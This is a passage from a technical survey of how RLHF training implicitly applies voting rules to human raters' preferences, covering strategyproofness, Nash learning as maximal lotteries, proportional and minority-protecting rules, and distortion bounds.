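5. Suppose the dictator ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The rule selects A, with a total utility of about 1, although B would give almost $k$. If only two responses can win, suppose instead that every rater ranks both of them near the bottom. The total is then close to zero. ∎

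Language models choose their responses at random, so methods that use chance matter most here. The short version of the proof cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for these methods too, but that theorem doesn't cover lotteries. The full proof correctly uses Gibbard's later work. By his 1977 theorem, a strategyproof method that uses ranked ballots and chance is a mixture of rules, each of which either depends on only one ballot or allows only two fixed options.

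Now suppose each rater has a private favourite that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and everyone's second choice is the same compromise, worth nearly 1. The compromise would give a total of almost $k$. A rule that picks one rater's favourite gives about 1. A fixed pair rarely includes the compromise if the list of responses is long. (A one-ballot rule might also exclude some responses and reach the compromise that way, which the published proof overlooks. Giving each rater many private favourites instead of one closes this gap.)

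Gibbard's 1977 theorem is about rankings, but a rater's comparisons can also reveal how strong their preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that no one has yet explicitly described every strategyproof rule for people who maximise expected utility. The bound is therefore best supported for methods that use only rankings or involve no chance.

The simple method of drawing a rater at random and following that rater's wishes reaches the bound. If no utility is negative, it achieves at least $1/k$ of the optimum, because each of the $k$ raters has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite. With 40 raters, about as many as worked on InstructGPT, the guarantee is only 2.5% of the optimum.

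Letting randomly drawn people decide seems to lose much less welfare with real preferences than in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, with the chatbot data coming from 2,387 people. On all four datasets, this method lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare. These results depend on the estimated preferences, which for the chatbot responses were based on just 15 features.

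### The median of the raters' weights

To do better than the general bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem, as Moulin did. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes medians of weights instead of favourite points. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the result of ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting.) It works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons.
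2. Around each rater's fitted weights, mark out a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights the rater answered from. The region shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons.
3. Pick one point from each rater's set and take the median of each weight separately. Do this for every possible combination of points, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Judge each candidate policy by the lowest average reward that any of these medians gives it, and choose the policy for which this figure is highest.

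The algorithm relies on an assumption about the average value of each feature across a policy's responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the averages the language model's policies can reach form a box with sides parallel to the axes. A change of policy can therefore raise or lower one feature's average, within its range, without changing the others.

Suppose for now that the algorithm has the exact weights. The best policy in the box pushes each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. With an odd number of raters, the median weight is positive exactly when most raters' weights are. The algorithm therefore takes a majority vote on whether to maximize or minimize each feature. Honesty is the best strategy in a vote between two options, and exaggerating a weight doesn't help because only the sign of the median matters.

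In the necklace example, with length as the only feature, two raters' fitted weights are negative and three are positive. The median is positive, so the algorithm chooses the long answer, as Black's rule does.

Without the box, a rater could misreport one feature to influence another. Rater 1 gained this way in the two-response example, where getting more of the first feature meant accepting less of the second. The features of real text are often linked in this way. A longer answer usually contains more facts but also more mistakes, and no policy can combine the greatest brevity with the greatest detail.

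### How good the guarantee is

In practice the algorithm has to estimate the weights, and an estimation error can give a median the wrong sign. The guarantee is therefore approximate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, misreporting gains rater $i$ at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when rater $i$'s comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the algorithm might choose. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the bound. Raters may still have a slight reason to exaggerate, to keep an estimation error from flipping the sign of a weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this kind of exaggeration does not weaken their guarantee on average utility.

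That guarantee says that, with honest raters, average utility falls short of the optimum by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the raters' comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median where the developer wants an average, and the second from estimation error. The second term is demanding because it grows with the number of raters. Doubling their number means that each must make four times as many comparisons to keep it constant. With 40 raters and 768 features, the factor $k\sqrt{d/n}$ doesn't fall to 1 until each rater has made about 1.2 million comparisons. The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but the paper is theoretical and reports no experiments that would show it.

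A more basic problem is that the first term relies on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as the number of raters grows. This is true if the weights are distributed symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters give length a weight of $+1$ and 40% give it $-3$. The average is $-0.6$, so shorter answers would maximise average utility. But the median is $+1$ however many raters there are, so the algorithm makes answers as long as it can. The minority with strong preferences loses for the same reason as the low-income students in the college example. Convergence to the best policy therefore requires an assumption about the distribution of raters' weights as well as the one about the box.

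Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box by having raters vote on specific choices instead of features. For each pair of options the model may face, a rule combines the raters' votes, and an extra vote for one option never makes the rule less favourable to it. They prove that any such method is strategyproof, and that it makes the choices raters prefer when they all have the same preferences. This works because a rater's total utility is a sum over separate choices, each between two options. It doesn't extend to a language model searching for the best of all possible responses.

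### Payments and weights

Other researchers change what raters pay or how much their answers count. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several hospitals or company departments sharing the cost of one fine-tuned model. They show that without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating its preferences. To counter this, they extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss their presence causes the others.

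Suppose each of the two necklace raters who favour medium would pay 2 to get it instead of long, and each of the other three would pay 1 to get long instead of medium. Medium wins by 4 to 3. If either of medium's supporters were absent, long would win by 3 to 2, so each supporter pays the difference of 1 and is still better off. If one of the other three claimed to value long at 3, long would win by 5 to 4, but that rater would owe 2 for an outcome worth 1 to them. Honesty is therefore best for each participant acting alone, but Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that VCG is vulnerable to collusion and to people who take part under several identities. VCG also suits customers better than contractors, who expect developers to pay them.

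Hao and Duan give more weight to raters whose past answers proved accurate, without using payments. They prove that raters then do best by answering honestly, and that the method's average error shrinks over time, while a median rule's error may not. But their raters report facts that road sensors later check, such as whether a road is congested, whereas no later observation will confirm that the medium necklace answer was better. For subjective judgments, Rawat points to older methods that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's.

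### Whether raters are strategic

All of this matters only if raters try to steer the model. Researchers long assumed that they don't. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) still described RLHF data labelers as assumed to be genuine.

The assumption is reasonable for paid contractors, even if they are no more honest than other raters. To gain by misreporting, the necklace raters would have to care how the finished model answers, know roughly how the developer combines the labels, and guess that medium and long are close. A contractor may never use the model and seldom knows how the developer will use the labels. Some contractors aren't giving their own opinion at all. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), their job is sometimes to extend the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge.

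Contractors do care about pay and effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes no bad intentions, but predicts that unmonitored raters will answer at random to save effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to pay raters for care that the company can't observe. Random answers do less harm than strategic ones. If the same share of answers on every pair are coin tosses, all vote shares move towards one half in the same proportion. The score gaps shrink, but with enough data the Borda order stays the same.

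Monitoring can create a different reason to misreport. A rater whose pay depends on agreeing with colleagues, or with an answer key, has an incentive to guess the expected choice. A rater who prefers short responses may then learn to choose long ones if those are the expected choice.

Members of the public who press a thumbs-up button or vote on a website often use the product, and some may have a political or commercial interest in what it tells others. They can also coordinate. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that developers can't apply contracts, performance tests or questions with known answers to anonymous users. It proposes judging users by whether they prefer the model already known to be the better of two. This would catch careless users, but a strategic user could answer honestly on most topics and misreport on the one they cared about.

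There is little direct evidence on whether raters misreport their preferences to influence a model. The political bias that Kleine Buening and colleagues worry about is a hypothetical example. Sun and colleagues confirmed in experiments with real language models that misreporting can benefit raters, but they supplied the false reports themselves. Hao and Duan cite behavioural evidence, but none of it involves raters trying to change how a language model behaves. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave false answers to screening questions about their background or the devices they owned to qualify for better-paid work. Some weather forecasters overstated the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence over the combined forecast. These cases suggest that people misreport when they can see what they stand to gain.

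## Voting rules built into training, 2023 to 2026

Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss rank responses by Borda count when every vote counts equally, although nobody chose that rule. A developer who wants a different rule can change the labels or the loss, or train the language model without scores.

### Majority labels

The simplest change is to replace the votes on each pair with one label for the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this Copeland RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. The scores then rank responses by the number of majority contests each one wins, which is the Copeland rule. In the five-rater example, the long answer wins two contests, the medium answer one and the short answer none, so the reward model ranks the long answer first.

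Majority labels discard the size of each majority. Because long wins every contest, the loss has no finite minimum, and the developer needs a small penalty on large scores. Long then leads medium by exactly as much as medium leads short, although the votes were 3–2 and 5–0 respectively. With the penalty from the Borda theorem at $\lambda=0.1$, both gaps are about 1.76.

Xiao and colleagues prove that, when raters have complete rankings, this method respects unanimity, elects any Condorcet winner and follows the majority ranking if there is one. Unanimity holds because if every rater prefers A to B, any majority that prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it. So A wins every contest that B wins, plus the one against B. The proof requires a separate score for each response. Ge and colleagues showed that the same loss can contradict unanimous raters when the reward is linear.

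Copeland does little to separate responses that form a cycle. In Mishra's profile, where response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each response wins one contest, so all three get the same score and the language model keeps its original odds among them. Duplicating response 2 breaks the tie in favour of response 1, which then has two wins. Copies can therefore change the result under Copeland, as they can under Borda, but exact copies can't displace a Condorcet winner.

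### When each pair has one label

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary reward learning often behaves this way already. They assume that exactly one rater compares any two responses to a prompt. Different raters may judge different pairs, and even one rater's judgments may form a cycle. They prove that, under this assumption, standard training elects the Condorcet winner and follows the majority ranking whenever these exist. They suggest that this explains why RLHF works in practice.

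The "majority" on each pair is then a single person. Suppose again that a randomly drawn rater judges each pair of necklace answers once. Medium always beats short, and the other two labels vary:

| Labels | Probability | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| long beats medium and short | 36% | long |
| medium beats long | 40% | medium |
| long beats medium, short beats long | 24% | three-way tie |

Long is the Condorcet winner among the five raters, but the Condorcet winner of their labels is more often medium than long. The theorem is correct about the labels, but it doesn't show that the reward model follows the majority of the raters.

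Collecting single labels on many prompts does not help either. If each label is drawn at random, the number of contests a response can expect to win is the sum of its vote shares, which is its Borda total. A reward model that treats many similar prompts alike will therefore learn the Borda order.

Majority labels from small panels have a milder form of the same problem. If 60% of a large population prefer long to both alternatives, the majority of a random panel of three will agree with them 64.8% of the time. Long needs a two-thirds share to come first, so the reward model would still favour medium. With a panel of five, the figure rises to 68.3%, which is just enough.

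It isn't clear how well the assumption describes real datasets. Xiao and colleagues justify it by saying that a second rater for each comparison would double the cost. But the InstructGPT raters each ranked four to nine responses at a time. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the comparisons can't form a cycle, and the "majority" preference is that person's own. Other datasets have several votes per pair, and Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments deliberately reduce such votes to majority labels. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of standard training largely incidental, and recommend real majority labels where developers can afford several raters.

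### Nash learning from human feedback

A reward model's scores always produce a ranking, even when the majority preferences form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability $\mathcal{P}(y\succ y')$ that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first. It can represent any set of vote shares, including cyclic ones.

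Training then becomes a game between two language models. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its response to the other's. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi'),\qquad \mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y\succ y')\big]$$

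If both players use $\pi^*$, neither can gain by switching, so $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any opponent.

Voting theorists already knew this solution as a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the two are the same. The margin by which raters prefer one response to another is $2\mathcal{P}(y\succ y')-1$, with ties counted as half a vote for each side. Doubling the payoffs and subtracting one doesn't change anyone's best strategy, so the policy with the best guaranteed win probability also has the best guaranteed margin.

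In Mishra's profile, response 1 beats 2 by 10 percentage points, 2 beats 3 by 50, and 3 beats 1 by 40. A lottery with probabilities $p_1,p_2,p_3$ ties with each of the three responses if

$$40p_3=10p_2,\qquad 10p_1=50p_3,\qquad 50p_2=40p_1.$$

The solution is a lottery that gives response 1 with probability 50%, response 2 with 40% and response 3 with 10%, and no model beats it. Response 2 has the highest Borda score, but a model that always gave it would lose 55–45 to one that always gave response 1.

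The lottery selects response 1 most often, although that response has the lowest Borda score of the three. Only response 3 beats response 1, and the lottery rarely selects response 3 because response 2 beats it by a wide margin.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery selects it every time, so in the five-rater example Nash learning always gives the long answer. Adding short answers to the data doesn't change this because, with unlimited data, the preference model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers medium to long stays at 40% whatever other responses the raters see. Munos and colleagues note that developers can therefore keep a preference model and add to it as the language model changes, whereas a reward model fitted to an earlier mix of responses goes out of date.

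Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, a claim that needs some qualification. They rely on a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt in which the group compares whole lotteries, and each comparison depends only on preferences over the responses in the two lotteries. These comparisons can form cycles, so this approach avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up a transitive ranking.

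The probabilities that the language model finally uses do depend on third responses. Suppose half of the 30% who rank the responses 1, 2, 3 now put response 3 above response 2:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After the change | 29% | 57% | 14% |

Response 2 is now more likely than response 1, although no rater has changed how they order the two. Losing votes has also raised response 2's probability. A rater whose true ranking is 1, 3, 2 could exploit this by claiming to prefer response 2 to response 3, which makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely.

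### Training towards the equilibrium

Solving the game for three responses takes a few lines of algebra, but a language model has far too many possible responses to solve it that way. Munos and colleagues approximate the solution with an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each step, the current model generates one response, and a blend of the current and original models generates another. The reward for reinforcement learning is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the first response beats the second.

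The blend keeps training stable. If a model trains only against its current self, it may cycle, learning to beat response 1 with response 3, then response 3 with response 2, and so on. The average of all its past versions might converge, but storing and running them all would take a lot of memory and compute. Munos and colleagues include the usual penalty for departing from the original model in both players' payoffs, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. They prove that the current model itself then approaches this equilibrium, with the KL divergence between them falling at least as fast as $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of every response separately.

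Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The most successful version won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF model, a figure that *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still quotes. But the six versions of Nash-MD ranged from 28% to 60%, depending on the blend, and a version trained by pure self-play won 49%. Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that one method was superior, since the result also depends on the quality of the preference and reward models. A test with a single AI judge also can't show how well a method handles disagreement among people.

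Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the effect of rater disagreement directly, on a much smaller problem. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name its favourite colour from red, green and blue. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons by simulated raters. One set of raters had the same preferences as in the five-rater example, with red, green and blue in place of medium, short and long. RLHF trained the model to answer red almost every time, while a Nash-type method led it to answer blue. When the researchers removed green, both methods led to blue. When three raters' preferences formed a cycle, the Nash-type method led the model to give each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green, apparently by chance.

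These results match the theory closely, as expected in such a simple case. The Nash-type method used the exact vote shares from the dataset instead of a learned preference model, and a tenth of every training batch was drawn evenly from the three colours so that all of them kept appearing. The experiment doesn't show that the method can find such an equilibrium when the options are paragraphs of text.

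### The objection to answering by chance

Users may object to a policy that deliberately gives conflicting answers to the same question, even though language models already choose their words partly at random. Suppose the responses in Mishra's profile were the three about a political party. Half of users would read that the party is fascist, 40% that it isn't, and 10% that the matter is complicated. Each user would see only one answer and wouldn't learn that the raters had disagreed.

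Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium mixture better reflects a divided population. In their example, three groups of raters of almost equal size have preferences that form a cycle. A tiny change in the size of one group makes reward learning switch completely from one response to another, but changes the equilibrium only slightly.

This argument works only when there is a cycle. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if two responses split the vote 51–49, both methods always give the majority's choice, and both switch if two voters in a hundred change sides. In the five-rater example, Nash learning never gives the medium answer, although two of the five raters like it best. A maximal lottery resolves cycles without having to overrule one of the majorities, but it doesn't represent minorities in proportion to their numbers.

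A developer who wants to avoid randomness could have the model always give the lottery's most probable response, but would then give up the guarantee against losing. In Mishra's profile, that response is response 1, which loses to response 3 by 70 to 30. In a cycle, every fixed response loses to another by majority vote. Whether avoiding such losses is worth giving inconsistent responses depends partly on how often raters' preferences form cycles, which nobody knows. If cycles are rare, the lottery will seldom mix responses, and its main practical difference from reward learning will be that it picks Condorcet winners.

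When every possible text is a candidate, there may be no Condorcet winner, even if a few obvious answers don't form a cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues respond that a good answer need only come from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which each member beats every response outside the group. A maximal lottery always selects from this set. This guarantee is useful if the set contains only a few good summaries, but McKelvey's theorem suggests that the set may include nearly every response when preferences vary along several dimensions.

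### Losses designed to imitate voting rules

A developer can instead keep the reward model and change its loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two smooth losses meant to imitate the Copeland and Kemeny rules. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. For the necklace answers, the Kemeny ranking is long, medium, short, which contradicts four comparisons. Putting medium ahead of long would contradict five. In Mishra's profile, the ranking is 2, 3, 1, which breaks the cycle by overruling the smallest majority.

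Their Kemeny loss for one comparison is $\sigma\big(-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))/\tau\big)$. As the positive number $\tau$ shrinks, this approaches 0 if the scores agree with the rater and 1 if they don't, so the total loss counts disagreements. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps rising as the gap between two misordered scores widens, but the Kemeny loss levels off, so one badly wrong prediction can't outweigh several correct ones. Because the loss is nearly flat for badly misordered pairs, training may get stuck. An and colleagues prove results about the best possible scores but don't claim that training will find them.

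The loss they call soft Copeland doesn't live up to its name. Let $m$ be the raters' margin on a pair, and let $\Delta$ be the score gap. Averaged over raters, the loss on that pair is

$$-m\,s(\Delta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2,$$

where $s$ is an S-shaped function that levels off on both sides of zero. If the penalty $\lambda$ is very small, the scores spread out until $s(\Delta)$ is close to one of its two limits on every pair. Minimising the loss then means satisfying as many votes as possible, which is the Kemeny rule. If $\lambda$ is large, the gaps stay so small that $s$ is almost a straight line, and the best scores are proportional to each response's average margin. That gives the Borda order. So in the five-rater example a heavy penalty puts medium first and a light one puts long first.

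The Copeland rule counts every majority equally, whatever its size, but the margin $m$ remains in this loss for every $\lambda$. In Mishra's profile, Copeland gives a three-way tie, while the loss with a light penalty ranks response 2 first. An and colleagues' limit theorem concerns the number of contests each response wins according to the fitted scores, and these may differ from the contests it wins among the raters. A developer who wants Copeland can use majority labels with the ordinary loss.

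Their experiments used simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, each with its own score, and no language model. The Kemeny loss always ranked a Condorcet winner first, while Bradley–Terry often failed to. (Their table of properties lists Kemeny as electing Condorcet winners but not a majority's first choice. This can't be right, because an option that most voters rank first is a Condorcet winner.)

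### Rules that protect minorities

All the rules described so far can ignore 49% of raters when the other 51% share a ranking. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead maximises the utility of the group that fares worst. This applies Rawls's principle to raters and requires utilities to be comparable between groups.

Suppose both groups of necklace raters value their favourite answer at 1 and their least favourite at 0, and the three raters who prefer the long answer give the medium one 0.9. Always giving the medium answer leaves the worse-off group at 0.9. Giving the medium answer about 91% of the time and the long answer otherwise brings both groups to about 0.91, the highest value the worse-off group can get. If the three raters valued the medium answer at only 0.1, the best mixture would be about 53% medium and 47% long.

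Group size does not affect the result, which would be the same if two people preferred medium and three million preferred long. This protects small minorities, but it also gives a handful of people with unusual tastes as much influence as everyone else, and it makes the result depend heavily on how groups are defined.

Kim and colleagues want influence in proportion to numbers. Their condition is that a response's probability should be at least some fixed fraction of the share of raters who rank it first. Drawing a rater at random and using that person's favourite would match those shares exactly, but nobody can compute first choices from pairwise vote shares alone. The researchers therefore use an upper limit. Anyone who ranks a response first votes for it in every comparison, so the share of such raters can't exceed the response's worst vote share. Their method makes each probability proportional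 to this limit:

$$u(y)=\min_{y'\neq y}p(y,y'),\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{u(y)}{\sum_{y'}u(y')}$$

In the five-rater example, the limits are 0.6 for long, 0.4 for medium and 0 for short, so the model gives the long answer 60% of the time and the medium answer 40%. In Mishra's profile, the result is 30%, 45% and 25%. Both results exactly match the shares of first choices.

The probabilities don't always match the proportional shares perfectly. If half of Mishra's first group swap responses 2 and 3, the first choices are unchanged, but the limits are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.40. These add up to 1.15, so the probabilities become 26%, 39% and 35%. Each response is certain to get at least $1/1.15$, or 87%, of its proportional share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the vote shares without knowing anyone's full ranking. But Kim and colleagues prove that, with $M$ responses, no method based on pairwise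 votes can guarantee more than $2/M$ of the proportional share (10% with 20 responses) for every possible population.

Copies of an answer also distort the rule's results. If the five raters split evenly between two identical long answers, each copy has a limit of 0.5. The medium answer's probability then falls from 40% to 29%, and falls further with each additional copy.

Proportionality conflicts with electing Condorcet winners, since a rule that always gives the long answer never gives the medium one that some raters prefer. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise by multiplying each $u(y)$ by $e^{\beta u(y)}$ before rescaling the probabilities, where $\beta$ is a setting of their rule and not the weight of the KL penalty. As $\beta$ grows, the model increasingly favours the response with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

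They tested the trade-off on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. Against a film chosen at random, ordinary reward learning won 78% of votes, Nash learning 77% and the proportional rule 60%. Under the proportional rule, the worst-served group of people with the same first choice got 49% of its share, while the other two methods left some groups with nothing. By misreporting its preferences, a group could raise the probability of its favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under ordinary reward learning, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the proportional rule with $\beta=1$.

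The results for language models were less clear. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, on simulated preferences over ten colours. The proportional rule gave the worst-served colour only 9% of its share, while DPO gave it almost nothing. They also trained the model on general instructions, using GPT-4.1 to simulate groups of raters who preferred different styles of answer. The worst-served group got 50% of its share under the proportional rule and 38% under DPO. When the groups differed in the level of expertise they preferred, the figures were 14% and 13% respectively.

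If raters supply full rankings, a developer can count first choices. Xiao and colleagues propose this as an approximation to the fairest target for a language model, and show how to adjust the loss so that the scores reproduce it. But a response that every rater ranked second would get no probability, even if it were the Condorcet winner. Halpern and colleagues instead fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the raters' vote shares. The developer can then train a language model on each one and pick between them at random, or show users several answers side by side.

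### The rules compared

The table assumes exact vote shares or utilities and no limits on the scores or probabilities that training can produce. "Unanimity" means that the rule never selects a response if every rater prefers the same other response to it. For rules that use chance, "independence" applies to the order of the probabilities.

| Rule | Unanimity | Elects Condorcet winner | Independence | Exact copies | Strategyproof |
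|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (standard reward learning) | yes | no | no | can change the winner | no |
| Copeland (majority labels) | yes | yes | no | can change the winner in a cycle | no |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | no | can change the winner in a cycle | no |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | yes | yes | no | no effect on other responses | no |
| Worst-off group | yes | no | no | no effect | no |
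| Proportional rule of Kim and colleagues | yes | no | no | favour the copied response | no |
| Random rater's favourite | yes | no | no | no effect on other responses | yes |

The last column reflects Gibbard's 1977 theorem. Under that theorem, a rule that is strategyproof, respects unanimity and treats raters alike must pick a rater at random and choose that rater's favourite. Pairwise vote shares don't reveal raters' first choices, so no rule based only on those shares can have all three properties.

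The methods developers have documented fall mostly in the first two rows, though developers usually don't mention voting. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT describes fitting one set of scores to all the raters' comparisons, which amounts to the Borda count under ideal conditions. The evidence that majority labels are common in deployed systems comes mainly from the survey by Halpern and colleagues, which cites eight earlier papers. The evidence for Nash learning, the Kemeny loss and the proportional rule consists of proofs and research experiments, some by Google DeepMind researchers.

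## How much average utility each rule can lose, from 2025

**Distortion** measures how much average utility raters can lose when a rule picks the wrong response, which the table of rules does not show. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule delivers. A rule with a distortion of 1 always picks the best response, while one with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half the best achievable average. The measure assumes that people's utilities share a common scale.

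Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion for elections in 2006. They found that it is infinite for the Borda count and for every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, because an option that all voters rank second can win under these rules even if it is worth almost nothing to anyone. Among rules that do not use chance, counting first choices has the lowest distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that voting theorists widely disregard this rule.

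### Mistakes that carry information

Those results assume that voters never make mistakes, so a ballot says nothing about how much a voter cares. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that raters do make mistakes, and make more of them when two responses are worth nearly the same to them. Each rater $i$ has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses with probability

$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(y'))\big).$$

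In this section, $\beta$ measures how reliably raters choose, not the weight of the KL penalty. At $\beta=5$, a rater picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of cases, but picks a response with utility 0.1 over one with utility 0 in only 62%.

Such mistakes can distinguish the two sets of utilities in the necklace example, which give the same rankings. Suppose a large population has the same proportions as the five raters, and everyone values their favourite answer at 1 and their least favourite at 0. If the 60% who favour the long answer value the medium one at 0.9, they often pick medium by mistake, and medium gets 62% of the vote against long. If they value medium at only 0.1, it gets 40%. In each case the Borda count and the maximal lottery both choose the answer with the higher average utility.

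### What every method can lose

Mistakes don't reveal everything, since even noisy comparisons leave the average utilities undetermined. Gölz and colleagues calculated the cost with an example in which one response, A, is special:

| Share of raters | Utility of A | Utility of every other response |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.1 |

At $\beta=5$, every vote is almost a tie, and a minority of 19.9% would make the ties exact. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves a rater's chance of choosing A only four times as far from one half. A method that uses one comparison per rater therefore can't identify A. If there are many responses, it will almost always choose another one, whose average utility is 0.08 instead of A's 0.2.

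The loss in this example is a factor of 2.5. As the majority's preference gets weaker and the minority shrinks to keep the votes tied, the factor approaches

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 2.53 at $\beta=5$ and very close to $\beta/2$ for larger values. No method can guarantee a smaller loss from one comparison per rater, however many raters there are. If each rater makes several comparisons, the same limit applies to any rule that is no more likely than a random draw to pick a response that loses every majority contest. Both the Borda count and maximal lotteries are rules of this kind.

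### Maximal lotteries and the Borda count

Maximal lotteries, the target of Nash learning, achieve this limit exactly. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\Big(\tfrac14 u-\ell v\Big), \qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

The number $\tfrac14$ is the curve's slope at zero, where it is steepest, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. The curve lies below its tangent at zero when $u$ is larger than $v$, and below the straight line joining its values at $-\beta$ and 0 when $u$ is smaller.

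Let $u$ be a rater's utility for a response drawn from the maximal lottery and $v$ the same rater's utility for the best response. Now average both sides over raters and draws. The left side becomes the lottery's vote share against the best response, minus one half, which can't be negative because nothing beats a maximal lottery. The right side must then be at least zero too, so the best average utility is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the lottery's. This ratio equals $D(\beta)$. ∎

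The Borda count compares the best response with the Borda winner only through their results against other responses. The proof for Borda therefore uses the inequality twice, and it guarantees a distortion of at most $D(\beta)^2$, or about 6.4 at $\beta=5$. Gölz and colleagues also proved that Borda's distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, twice that of a maximal lottery. The exact value is unknown, but it lies between about $\beta$ and the order of $\beta^2$.

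### When the language model must stay near its starting point

Developers limit how far training can move a language model, and this can make reward learning much worse. Here is a version of Gölz and colleagues' example, again at $\beta=5$:

| Share of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

If 99.5% of the responses sampled for comparison are C, the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C. B gets 3.1% of the vote against C and A gets 3.0%, so the reward model ranks C first, B second and A last, although about 71% of raters would choose A over B.

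This does no harm if the language model can learn to write C. But suppose it starts out writing A and B equally often and C almost never, and the limit on KL divergence is $\ln 2$. The model can then move from an even split to always writing A or always writing B, but it can't make C common. Training then steers the model to B, which is worth about an eighth as much as A. At $\beta=10$, a similar example with a smaller minority loses a factor of more than 600. In general the loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

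Nash learning avoids this problem. Its opponent is subject to the same limit, so the best permitted policy is among the opponents it must not lose to, and the proof for maximal lotteries applies unchanged. The guarantee also covers training with a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, if we compare the trained policy with policies that are no further from the starting model.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limit on drift |
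|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per rater | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning (maximal lottery) | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| Standard RLHF and DPO (Borda) | between about $\beta$ and order $\beta^2$ | can be exponential in $\beta$ |

The entries for standard RLHF assume that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. If the choice of one response affects the choice of the other, the loss can be unbounded for any $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits its leaderboard the same way and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

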